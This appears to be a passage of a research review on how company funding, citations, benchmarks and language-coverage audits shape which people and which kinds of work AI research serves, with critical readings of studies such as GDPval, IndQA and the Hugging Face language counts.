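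Birhane and colleagues picked the most cited papers because these show what the field rewards. But highly cited papers also tend to describe methods that many others can use, and researchers who improve a general training algorithm have little reason to say who will benefit. A sample of typical papers might contain more projects with a specific social aim.

Many projects that apply language technology to social problems are published outside the field's own conferences. In *Good Intentions Beyond ACL*, LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 309,208 papers on language technology for those relevant to one of the 17 United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, which include health, education and reduced inequality. They compared papers published through the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, with papers published elsewhere.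 They also classed researchers with at least three ACL papers as insiders to the field.

Since 2020, less than 5% of the socially relevant papers have appeared in the ACL's venues or closely associated ones. Researchers outside the ACL community wrote most of the rest, and even researchers within it were about three times as likely to address a social goal when they published elsewhere. Of the socially relevant papers in outside venues, 46.5% concerned health and 25.1% education. In the ACL's collection, the most common goal was peace, at 25.6%, which probably reflects work on detecting hate speech.

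Part of this contrast arises because outside venues published 81% of the papers in the sample. They would have most of the socially relevant ones even if every venue published such papers at the same rate. The sample also includes papers tagged simply as machine learning, and one of the study's examples of socially relevant work, on radiology and dermatology, has little to do with language technology. The classifier agreed with human readers 77.5% of the time on a test set from outside venues, and it missed about a third of the papers those readers considered relevant.

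The threefold difference among insiders is harder to explain away, because the same kind of researcher wrote all of those papers. It could mean that reviewers inside the field reject applied work, or that researchers prefer to present a health tool to doctors. LeFevre and colleagues could not tell which. They found that socially relevant papers tended to appear in less cited venues than other language technology papers in the same discipline, notably in computer science and medicine, although the reverse was true in the social sciences. A young computer scientist who wants an academic job may therefore have a reason to choose other problems.

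### Influence on other researchers

Companies might steer university research without paying for it, if academics follow their lead. In Klinger and colleagues' data, papers with a company author averaged 26.5 citations, and other papers averaged 13.6. Company papers were still cited clearly more after the researchers accounted for publication year and topic, so the popularity of companies' subjects does not fully explain the gap.

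The study of 49,811 conference papers found a similar lead for company-funded papers. Their median was 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded ones. These medians are more reliable than the study's headline result, that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. Those percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. Because the h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, the smaller of two groups of equal quality would get the higher percentage, and the company-funded group is by far the smallest.

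The same study takes a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%, so funding type is a weak predictor of how often a paper is cited.

The evidence that company-funded research is insular is even weaker. The share of citations that company-funded papers gave to other company-funded papers was about two percentage points above average, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each cited their own kind at rates even further above average. The work that company-funded papers cited was also about three months newer, on average, than the work that unfunded papers cited (4.79 years old against 5.03).

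Researchers sometimes cite a paper because they used a tool it introduced, not because they adopted its research agenda. Some of the most cited company papers introduce tools, such as PyTorch, Meta's widely used library for building AI models. A university team that used PyTorch to recognise Swahili speech would cite Meta, even though Meta had no part in choosing Swahili.

AI may still narrow the research of scientists who only use it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published from 1980 to 2025. They excluded computer science, so their results concern the users of AI rather than the labs that develop it. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, about 0.75% of the total.

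To measure the range of topics, they used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates that place papers on similar subjects close together. For each batch of papers, they measured the distance from the central point to the farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI than for other papers. It was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

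A measure that depends on the farthest paper in a batch is sensitive to a few unusual papers. Hao and colleagues therefore also checked how evenly the papers spread across the map, and found that AI papers clustered more. This concentration was related to the availability of data, as scientists used AI more where data were already plentiful. It was almost unrelated to which topics funders favoured.

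Individual scientists have considerable incentives to use AI. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, although ambitious scientists may also be quicker to take up AI. If AI draws scientists towards plentiful data, people whose illnesses or surroundings are poorly documented could lose attention even though nobody decided to neglect them. Hao and colleagues did not test this. The contraction they found in the range of topics studied was modest, at under 5%, and they could not establish that AI caused it.

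### Unpublished work and unnamed beneficiaries

Companies keep some of their research secret, and what they publish seems to be becoming a less reliable guide to the rest. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that publication fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and especially sharply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. In Stanford HAI's yearly lists of the 100 most cited AI publications, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, while industry's share of notable models kept growing. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

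Because companies keep some research secret, their papers could make them look more or less commercial than they are. They may have unpublished work on advertising, and they certainly have some on health. For example, a count of papers would hardly register the physicians' feedback that OpenAI collected for its health feature. The evidence is also old, since the comparison of topics by Klinger and colleagues ends in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT gave AI companies a mass market.

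Even a complete list of AI papers would not show who benefits from the research. A paper on medical scans may help only hospitals that can afford a scanner, while a paper on compressing models may help a village clinic with an old phone. Breakdowns of papers by language, or of public funding for health research by disease, come closer to identifying a population, but most AI papers are about methods that aren't specific to any population.

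Bibliometric studies also have trouble separating the influence of money from good judgement. Companies may have picked deep learning, the method behind today's language models, because it gave the most progress per dollar of research. Acemoglu and Linn could use the baby boom to test the same explanation for drugs, but studies of AI papers have no equivalent. Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers who move from a university to a company and checking whether their topics change. This would be informative, but people who were about to change topic anyway may be the most likely to move.

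### The case for concentrated research

Defenders of the current agenda can accept most of these findings and still deny that its narrowness did any harm. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and companies applied it almost at once. The narrow line of work that followed, which required a lot of computing power, produced the general models that did well in the Rwandan study. If the same people had worked on hundreds of specialised problems instead, a model that could handle medicine in Kinyarwanda might have taken longer to arrive. Companies also gave away some of what they built, including PyTorch.

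This defence has grown stronger since 2020. Klinger and colleagues worried then that deep learning was too opaque for high-stakes medical decisions, too unreliable outside its training data, and too dependent on large datasets to suit fields such as education. They warned that if it crowded out other methods, some communities could be left without systems adapted to their needs. Opacity is still a problem, but general models have proved useful to far more people than that argument implied.

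The history of deep learning also supports the case for keeping a range of methods alive. Its central ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they achieved little until faster chips and larger datasets became available in the 2010s. In the 1980s, a prominent approach was the expert system, a program that follows rules taken from human specialists. If every researcher had concentrated on expert systems, there might have been nobody left to develop neural networks when the chips arrived. Klinger and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to maintain unfashionable methods, because the benefits of a later breakthrough would go mostly to others. This is a good argument for public funding of alternatives, but it doesn't show that they would favour poorer populations, since an unfashionable method can also serve rich customers.

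A concentrated agenda does less damage if researchers elsewhere can quickly use the results to help the people they care about. The work on health and education that LeFevre and colleagues found outside the ACL could reflect this division of labour, with specialists developing methods and others applying them. But the newest methods seem to have reached outsiders slowly. Among socially relevant papers since 2020 whose abstracts mention large language models, 68.7% had at least one insider author, although outsiders wrote most of the socially relevant papers overall. Outsiders also relied more on older techniques. Tracing citations from the applied papers back to the methods they used would show how long new methods take to reach applied researchers, but LeFevre and colleagues did not do this.

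## Which work and which people benchmarks measure

Benchmarks are a better guide than papers to what researchers are trying to improve. Companies and universities often use the same ones, so benchmarks also give some idea of the goals behind companies' unpublished research. Whoever designs a benchmark chooses which tasks it includes, and that choice can influence whose work AI becomes good at.

### How a benchmark steers research

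Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, writes in *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) that a high score on a popular benchmark is treated as a sign of successful research, which helps academics publish papers and win grants. Companies also have an incentive to score well, since they advertise new models with their benchmark scores.

Benchmarks also influence training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. This requires many tasks that a program can score, which developers can create by imitating those in a benchmark. According to Epoch AI, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such tasks in the following year.

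Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model the process as a game between a benchmark's designer and a lab. The designer gives each task a weight in the overall score, and the lab puts its effort wherever the score rises most for the cost. If the only tasks are coding and legal work, then

improvement in legal work = a × (weight on legal work) + b × (weight on coding).

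Here a is how much legal work improves when the score rewards it, and b is how much it improves as a by-product of effort on coding. Coding also improves by b as a by-product of effort on legal work. In the table, which uses invented values, a is 2, b is 1, and coding improves by 4 when the score rewards it.

| Weight on coding | Weight on legal work | Improvement in coding | Improvement in legal work |
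|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 2 |

Legal work gains 1 point through spillover from a benchmark that doesn't cover it, and would gain 2 points from a benchmark of its own. The dispute between steering and spillover is largely about how big b is compared with a.

In the model, a designer also has a reason to neglect some valuable work on purpose. For a single task worth w to society, the best weight is wx/(x + rs), where x is how much the task improves per unit of weight, s is the noise in its score and r is the lab's aversion to risk. A perfectly reliable test gets the full weight w, and a test for which rs equals x gets half. A noisy score makes the lab's reward for effort uncertain, and the designer counts that risk as a drawback. A designer who cares a lot about legal work may therefore give it little weight if graders can't agree on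 what good legal work looks like.

### Which jobs the tests cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market. Agents are AI systems that complete a task in many steps, for example by browsing websites and editing files. The study covers 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, and 1,016 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of what people do at work.

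The researchers arranged the O*NET data in two trees. One runs from 23 job families, such as legal work, down to occupations and their duties. The other divides work into 41 general activities, such as getting information. Since many benchmarks contain long runs of similar tasks, the researchers drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little variety, which left 10,288 tasks. They gave GPT-5 the instructions for each task and asked it to list every branch of the trees that the task belonged to. They took the number of workers and the typical pay in each occupation from official statistics, and used another language model to judge which duties were digital and which were physical.

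GPT-5 placed 91.2% of the tasks in the tree of occupations and 95.5% in the tree of activities. People who checked samples of its answers agreed with about 90% of them in the check described in the paper's main text, and with 92–93% in a larger check described in an appendix. Many of the disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as programming.

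Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that rely heavily on computers hardly appear:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The benchmarks also focus mostly on getting information and working with computers, which represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each activity is weighted by its importance to each job. They focus very little on dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

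The mapping's error rate of about 10% is too small to explain gaps this large. The sampling matters more for the interpretation, because Wang and colleagues took no more than 300 tasks from most benchmarks, so an obscure test counts about as much as one that every lab reports. Their figures describe what benchmark designers have written. Labs' priorities could be more or less lopsided, especially as companies also have private tests.

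Hudson (2026) found a similar pattern in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, which sorted 452 public benchmarks, including ordinary question-and-answer tests, into the same 41 activities and found none for physical or managerial activities. Wang and colleagues found at least some coverage of 85.4% of the activities, probably because they counted every activity a task involved, whereas Hudson classified whole benchmarks by what they mainly measure.

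Both studies measure benchmarks against American jobs. Benchmarks that matched US employment exactly would contain more management and law, but they might still contain nothing relevant to a smallholder in Malawi or a street trader in Lagos. Employment figures also omit unpaid work and private life. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI in everyday life and work. Many wanted AI to do most of a task while they kept the final say. A test that scores only the finished product can't measure whether AI leaves them that control.

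### Easy scoring or revenue

Wang and colleagues think benchmarks favor programming because it is convenient to test. Programming tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the answer by running the code. The researchers doubt that economic value is the main reason, because few benchmarks cover management, which is highly digital and one of the most valuable fields by total pay.

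This seems to contradict the theory that innovators follow expected revenue. But total pay is a poor guide to what AI companies can earn from a field, and coding tools are among their most successful products. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic, whose Claude models are popular with programmers, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Since coding is both easy to score and lucrative, its dominance fits either explanation. Other kinds of work are more informative:

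| Kind of work | Easy to score? | Lucrative? | Attention from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | No | Among the first training tasks |
| Management and legal work | Mostly not | Yes | Few public benchmark tasks |
| Tasks in office software | Partly | Yes | Growing quickly in training |
| Personal care | No | Mostly not | Few public benchmark tasks |

Mathematics and management suggest that ease of scoring matters more than revenue, but office software suggests the opposite. Timing helps explain the difference. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training tasks. Tasks in mathematics and coding came first, but the interviewees saw strong growth in business tasks such as filing reports and navigating Salesforce, a program for managing customers. The newsletter SemiAnalysis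 describes practice versions of Slack, Gmail and other office software. Ease of scoring probably decided where this kind of training began, and revenue increasingly decides which harder work is worth making scorable.

Academics, who have no product to sell, wrote many of the 43 public benchmarks, while companies pay for their own training tasks. This difference matters for people with little money. If labs neglect Punjabi health questions only because nobody has a good way to score them, a new benchmark might be enough to change that. But if labs neglect them because the work would bring in little revenue, somebody will also have to pay for it.

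### GDPval and the value of office work

OpenAI used economic value to choose the occupations in its benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its duties were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

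Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay. In a hypothetical example, a million clerks earning $40,000 each earn $40 billion in total and would rank above 200,000 lawyers earning $150,000 each, who earn $30 billion in total. The rule therefore includes large occupations with ordinary pay, but includes small occupations only if their pay is very high.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours each on average. Other professionals score a model by comparing its work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published covered 47.8% of Wang and colleagues' tree of occupations, as much as any other benchmark, so choosing tasks by economic value produced a broader test than most.

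OpenAI's GDPval benchmark first selects sectors by their share of US GDP, which excludes agriculture because it makes up only about 1%. Using the GDP of a low-income country would often have kept agriculture in, but the next step would still have excluded most farmers because their work is physical. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, on personal data or on knowledge that is hard to write down. It therefore leaves out much of what a nurse or a manager does, even though both kinds of job can appear in the benchmark.

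GDPval and similar tests also provide some evidence on whether skill in coding carries over to other work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software can help with tasks in many fields, but argue that programming tests miss what is particular to each. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three benchmarks of work other than coding:

| Benchmark | Work it covers | Best score in February 2026 |
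|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing in 44 occupations | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects such as video editing and 3D design | 4% |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because the scoring rules differ and the freelance projects took people 29 hours on average. Some of the test set-ups limited what the models could do, for example by not providing Photoshop. Still, strong coding models were far from competent at design work. Their good results on GDPval are consistent with coding skill transferring to office work, but labs were also training models on office tasks by then. The best GDPval score was 47.6% when the benchmark came out in 2025, and nobody outside the labs can tell how much of the rise since then came from training aimed at such work.

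### Tasks that workers want to hand over

Wages measure what employers pay for a task, so a benchmark based on wages gives more weight to work that employers would save money by automating. Workers may want different tasks automated. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much they would want an AI system to do some of their tasks for them, if it could do them completely. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but for only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

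Shao and colleagues also asked AI experts what current systems could do, and compared workers' wishes with the products of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. They concluded that investment was badly matched to demand, because 41.0% of the links between companies and tasks involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate. But workers gave about 54% of all the tasks an average rating of 3 or lower. If that was the cutoff for little desire, start-ups chose unwanted tasks slightly less often than they would have by chance. The imbalance between occupations was bigger, since both start-ups and research papers concentrated on computing.

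*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey into a test with 130 tasks from 35 occupations. The difference from GDPval is clearest for reporters, whose GDPval task is to edit an article from a packet of sources already assembled. Reporters most wanted help checking facts, so JobBench has a task that requires comparing several years of water-quality data with official guidance. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% in May 2026.

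Wages and ease of scoring still influenced the selection. Li and colleagues started with occupations whose average desire for automation was above 3, but then ranked them by total wages, so a badly paid occupation could drop out however much its workers wanted help. They kept only duties that were digital and could be graded, and dropped any task on which their trial runs together met less than 90% of the grading criteria.

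Haupt and colleagues used the same survey to examine a collection of older tests, most of them multiple-choice. Few questions drew on activities that workers wanted AI to improve, and the mathematics questions always served workers' wishes less well than the others did. Judging tests by workers' wishes is a narrow standard, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves out consumers, students and scientists. It also doesn't count whether a mathematics question tests reasoning skills that might help with other work.

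Workers' wishes can also conflict with other people's interests. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) reports that people are more willing to hand over a task the less meaningful they find it. Automating such tasks could make their jobs more pleasant, but if a task really is pointless, as a weekly report might be, doing it faster doesn't help anyone else. Asking workers to rate their job duties also misses the needs of unemployed people and of patients who can't find a doctor.

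### IndQA and Indian culture

OpenAI has also created a benchmark for a specific population. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, written in 12 languages, including Punjabi and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, who wrote the questions, ideal answers and grading criteria.

The company says it started the project because about 80% of people don't speak English as their main language, leading models already do so well on existing multilingual tests that the scores provide little information, and those tests mostly involve translation or multiple choice. It calls India an obvious place to start because about a billion people there don't mainly use English, and because India is ChatGPT's second-largest market. Market-size theory would predict the second reason, although a purely charitable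 project might also have started in India because of the first. OpenAI says it hopes to create similar tests for other regions. The charitable explanation will become more convincing if it chooses populous countries with few paying users.

IndQA can reveal failures that a translated American exam would miss, such as misunderstanding a local custom. But its ten subjects include food, religion, literature and sport, but not health or farming, so a model could improve greatly on the Punjabi questions without getting any better at recognising a dangerous pregnancy. IndQA also omits several official languages, including Urdu and Assamese.

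OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for scores to improve, but makes them little use for judging how well models handle ordinary questions. It may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors'. Because the questions differ between languages, OpenAI warns against using the scores to compare languages.

### Tests based on public priorities

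Aspen Digital starts with problems that the public considers urgent and plans to turn them into benchmarks. To choose the first problem, it looked for a UN Sustainable Development Goal that people cared about, that was behind schedule, that AI could plausibly help with, and that AI developers had neglected. In a 2021 poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, ending hunger was among the top priorities. But only 3.6% of 13,592 projects in a database of AI work on the goals dealt with hunger, compared with about 25% for health and 36% for industry and infrastructure.

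Aspen Digital judged whether AI could help with a problem by looking for published evidence, so a problem that researchers have ignored can look like one that AI can't solve. Gender equality scored poorly, partly because there was little published evidence that AI could advance it.

Aspen Digital's *Feeding the Future* (2026) surveyed 115 people who work on food security. They ranked six broad challenges, and 98 of them then chose between possible strategies. The survey did not mention AI, so that people would describe what they needed rather than what they thought a computer could do. The most popular strategy was to give people more say in how land is governed, followed by more transparent government management of the food system. Most existing AI projects on food security, however, are about growing food.

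The scoring may partly explain this difference. Strategies that helped with several challenges ranked highest overall, while drip irrigation, which ranked highly for only one, did not. People working in the least developed regions also gave high priority to production problems. North Americans were overrepresented, so Aspen Digital gave more weight to answers from people working in regions with more hunger, but 40 of the 115 participants hadn't named a region. The participants were also professionals, whose priorities may differ from those of hungry people.

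Aspen Digital's AI for Food Security Working Group has made land governance its focus for 2026. Some of that work is hard to check automatically, which is the problem that led other benchmark designers to choose software. A program can check whether a model found an error in a land register, but it can't easily check whether villagers got a fair hearing. If the group tests only what is easy to check, it may miss what the practitioners asked for. If it includes the rest, the scores will be noisier, and by Haupt and colleagues' reasoning a cautious lab will have less incentive to try to raise them.

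## Audits of language coverage

More than 7,000 languages are in use, and very few have a benchmark as elaborate as IndQA, so researchers have looked for other signs of which languages developers neglect. Some count the datasets, models and papers for each language, which suggests where effort has gone. Others compare how well the same system works in different languages, which comes closer to what a speaker would notice.

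### The first audits

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by the material available for building language technology. They used two large catalogues to count labelled datasets, in which people have marked the right answers, and measured unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
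|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Bhojpuri, Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Indonesian, Ukrainian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4, "Underdogs" | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0, whose languages had almost no digital text, contained 88% of the languages but only about one in seven speakers. Joshi and colleagues thought it would probably be impossible to bring these languages into the digital world. The 25 languages in the top two classes covered more than half of all speakers. The shortage of text is therefore much worse when measured by languages than by speakers.

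Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, built this choice into a measure of how well technology meets the world's needs. They started with the utility of a technology in each language, which is its test score divided by the best possible score. Where no maximum exists, they divided by the best score in any language. They then took a weighted average over all languages, in which the weight on language l is

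n_l^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages).

Here n is the number of speakers, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user of the measure chooses. When τ is 1, every speaker counts equally, and when τ is 0, every language counts equally. The table applies the measure to two invented languages.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on language A (90 million speakers, utility 0.9) | 90% | 75% | 50% |
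| Weight on language B (10 million speakers, utility 0.3) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Overall score | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Raising language B's utility by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the overall score at τ = 1, which weights languages by their number of speakers, but 0.05 at τ = 0, which weights them equally. The choice of τ therefore changes which languages take priority. When Blasi and colleagues weighted languages only by speakers, their priorities included Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already served fairly well. With an intermediate weighting, the priorities included Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and weighting languages more equally favoured small ones such as North Sami.

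Translation from English had a utility score of 0.25 when weighted by speakers and about 0.005 when weighted by languages. The second figure is low mainly because published results covered only 101 languages and the rest counted as zero. Counting untested languages as zero was reasonable when developers built a separate system for each language, but a general model may handle a language that nobody has tested. The first figure is also hard to interpret, because a utility of 1 meant matching the score for translation between Serbian and Croatian, which are nearly the same language.

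Blasi and colleagues also examined whether the number of papers on a language depended more on how many people speak it or on those speakers' economic weight. They assigned each language the same share of national GDP as its speakers' share of the population. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl received 1.3% of Mexico's GDP, even if its speakers earn less than average. GDP predicted the number of papers better than the number of speakers did. Because GDP is the number of people multiplied by their average income, this suggests that income matters as well as the number of speakers, as market-size theory predicts. But universities write most of the papers, and rich countries have more universities, so researchers could be studying the languages used around them rather than responding to customer demand.

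Economic demand explained the research on translation less well. Blasi and colleagues estimated the demand for translation between two languages from trade. Russia supplied 16.8% of Azerbaijan's imports, so they assigned Russian that share of the demand for translation into Azerbaijani. Several of the highest-ranked pairs, such as Albanian and Italian, had attracted little or no research. But the ranking ignores population size, so it favours small countries with one dominant trading partner, even though they may be poor markets.

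### Public models for 6,003 languages

The first audits came before ChatGPT. Occhini and colleagues updated them with data on 6,003 languages and archived copies of Hugging Face from each December between 2020 and 2025. They ranked the languages by number of models and described how that number falls with rank using a power law, in which the language at rank k has C/k^α models, where C is a constant and a larger α means a steeper decline.

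Two curves fitted the data better than one. Down to about rank 116 (Maithili, a language of India and Nepal), α is 0.89, so doubling the rank reduces the number of models by 46%. Below that, α is 1.69, and doubling the rank reduces the number by 69%.

Almost all the languages above the break are official languages of a state or an international body. Occhini and colleagues see the break as the line between languages with and without institutional support. That is plausible, but official languages also tend to have more speakers and more text. Multilingual models could contribute too if many of them list the same hundred or so languages, because the number of models per language would then fall sharply after those languages.

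The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly models are distributed across languages. It is 0 if every language has the same number of models and close to 1 if one language has them all. It equals the average difference in model counts between two randomly chosen languages, divided by twice the average count. The coefficient is 0.910 for all models and 0.966 for single-language models alone. Including multilingual models therefore makes coverage only slightly more even, and part of that improvement may not be real, because a developer can list a language that the model handles badly.

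Occhini and colleagues conclude that the disparities are widening exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages with very few models, such as Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four. The absolute gap is growing, but it would grow even if every language's total rose by the same percentage. Occhini and colleagues also point out that another English model adds little for English speakers. A first good model in Wolaytta could make more difference than the next thousand in English. The gap in model counts is therefore a poor measure of the gap in benefit.

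To see how far population explains the counts, Occhini and colleagues fitted the equation

log(models) = a + 0.312 × log(speakers)

to the 1,732 languages with at least one model. The number of speakers accounts for about 30% of the variance in the logarithm of the model count, which leaves 70% for other causes and chance. The equation predicts about five times as many models for Igbo as for Breton, rather than the equal numbers they have. Nigerian Pidgin has ten models for some 85 million speakers, and Chittagonian, spoken by about 13 million people in Bangladesh, has one.

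Nigerian Pidgin falls in roughly the lowest 5% of languages relative to the equation's prediction, but some languages would fall that low by chance alone. The geographical pattern is more convincing. Large languages with unusually few models are concentrated in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, while most languages with unusually many are European, including Latin, Ancient Greek and several Saami languages.

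Most languages in some wealthy countries also lack models. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of those in Australia. But people in California who speak a language with few speakers can often use a model in English instead, so the lack of a model may harm them less than it would harm someone with no second language.

These counts are weak evidence of priorities inside labs. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the totals include models from students and hobbyists. Claude is not available for download, so it is not counted for any language it handles. The counts also omit the labs' own choices, such as how much text in each language to use for training, which speakers to hire as annotators and which languages to test before a launch.

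Occhini and colleagues also measured coverage by eight commercial model families, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For each year from 2020 to 2024, they added up the speakers of every language that at least one available model covered. Coverage grew fastest at the start because developers can add many languages to a model at once, whereas mobile phones and personal computers spread slowly at first. This supports the spillover hypothesis, but the researchers counted a language as covered however badly the model performed in it, and they counted people who speak two covered languages twice.

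### Papers on African languages

Within Africa, too, a language's number of speakers only partly predicts how much research it receives. For *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), Belay, Hussen and colleagues searched 36,494 papers for work on African language technology. Two language models made a first selection, which the researchers checked by hand, leaving 1,902 papers from 2005 to 2025. The table shows some of the languages that appear most often in titles and abstracts, with the combined number of first- and second-language speakers for each.

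| Language | Speakers | Papers | Papers per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 57 million | 204 | 3.6 |
| Swahili | 150 million | 140 | 0.9 |
| Twi | 9 million | 105 | 11.7 |
| Hausa | 77 million | 73 | 0.9 |
| Igbo | 31 million | 39 | 1.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 121 million | 25 | 0.2 |

Amharic has far more papers than Swahili, although Swahili has more than twice as many speakers. The total for Twi is even more surprising, but a keyword search could have inflated it by matching the first letters of "Twitter". The search also misses papers that don't name a language in the title or abstract, or that have no English abstract.

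Languages with more speakers tend to attract more papers, but other causes account for most of the variation. Across the 17 languages with more than 20 papers, the correlation between speakers and papers in Belay and colleagues' figures is 0.45, or 0.63 without Nigerian Pidgin. Their conclusion that the number of speakers has little or no direct correlation with research is therefore too strong.

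The speaker numbers are uncertain. Belay and colleagues report about 36 million more speakers of Nigerian Pidgin than Occhini and colleagues do. Joshi and colleagues reported only 18 million Swahili speakers, probably because they left out second-language speakers. Any claim that a language has too little research for its size depends partly on who counts as a speaker.

Research on low-resource languages concentrates on a few of them. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (McGiff and Nikolov, 2025) reviewed 54 studies on generating text with little data. The studies covered 295 languages, but 13% of the studies included Bengali and 11% included Hindi. *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Lupaşcu, Rogoz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 studies of models that combine at least two kinds of input, such as text and images. These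 studies covered 96 languages. Hindi appeared in 31 studies, and 42 languages appeared in only one each.

### How well current models perform

Older systems performed poorly in languages with little data. Joshi and colleagues reported a 2019 test in which a multilingual system had to match English sentences with their translations. The error rate was 7.8% for Arabic, 45.6% for Swahili, 60.7% for Amharic and 83.5% for Breton.

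The best models of 2025 and 2026 have much smaller gaps, at least in languages with millions of speakers. The closed models in the HealMed benchmark lost only a few points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, and most of the models in the Rwandan health study did almost as well in Kinyarwanda as in English. These tests are too different from the 2019 test to give a rate of improvement. But a system that failed to match almost half of the Swahili sentences could hardly have answered medical questions in Swahili, so the gap with English has very probably narrowed.

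The gap has narrowed less for open models, which people can download and run themselves. The HealMed scores of one such model, Qwen2.5-72B, fell much further in the same three languages. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) describes a 2025 evaluation of ten open models that found lower performance in Bengali than in English in every model family, especially for smaller models such as Mistral. Small, open models are often the cheapest to run, so the people least able to pay may also face the widest gap.

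Roy and Roy attribute the gap in Bengali mainly to a shortage of text and to the way models divide it into tokens. Bengali makes up less than 0.5% of web content, although it has about 242 million native speakers. One large collection contains 30 billion tokens of Bengali, and another contains 2 trillion tokens of English, 67 times as many. The two figures come from separate projects, so the ratio illustrates the scale of the difference but doesn't describe what any particular lab uses. Bengali also needs more tokens for the same content. In their example, "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali.

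Roy and Roy assume that any general-purpose model will explain a programming error in English. But results in Kinyarwanda, which has far fewer speakers than Bengali, suggest that models can now perform well in a language with little text, though the shortage may matter more for harder tasks.

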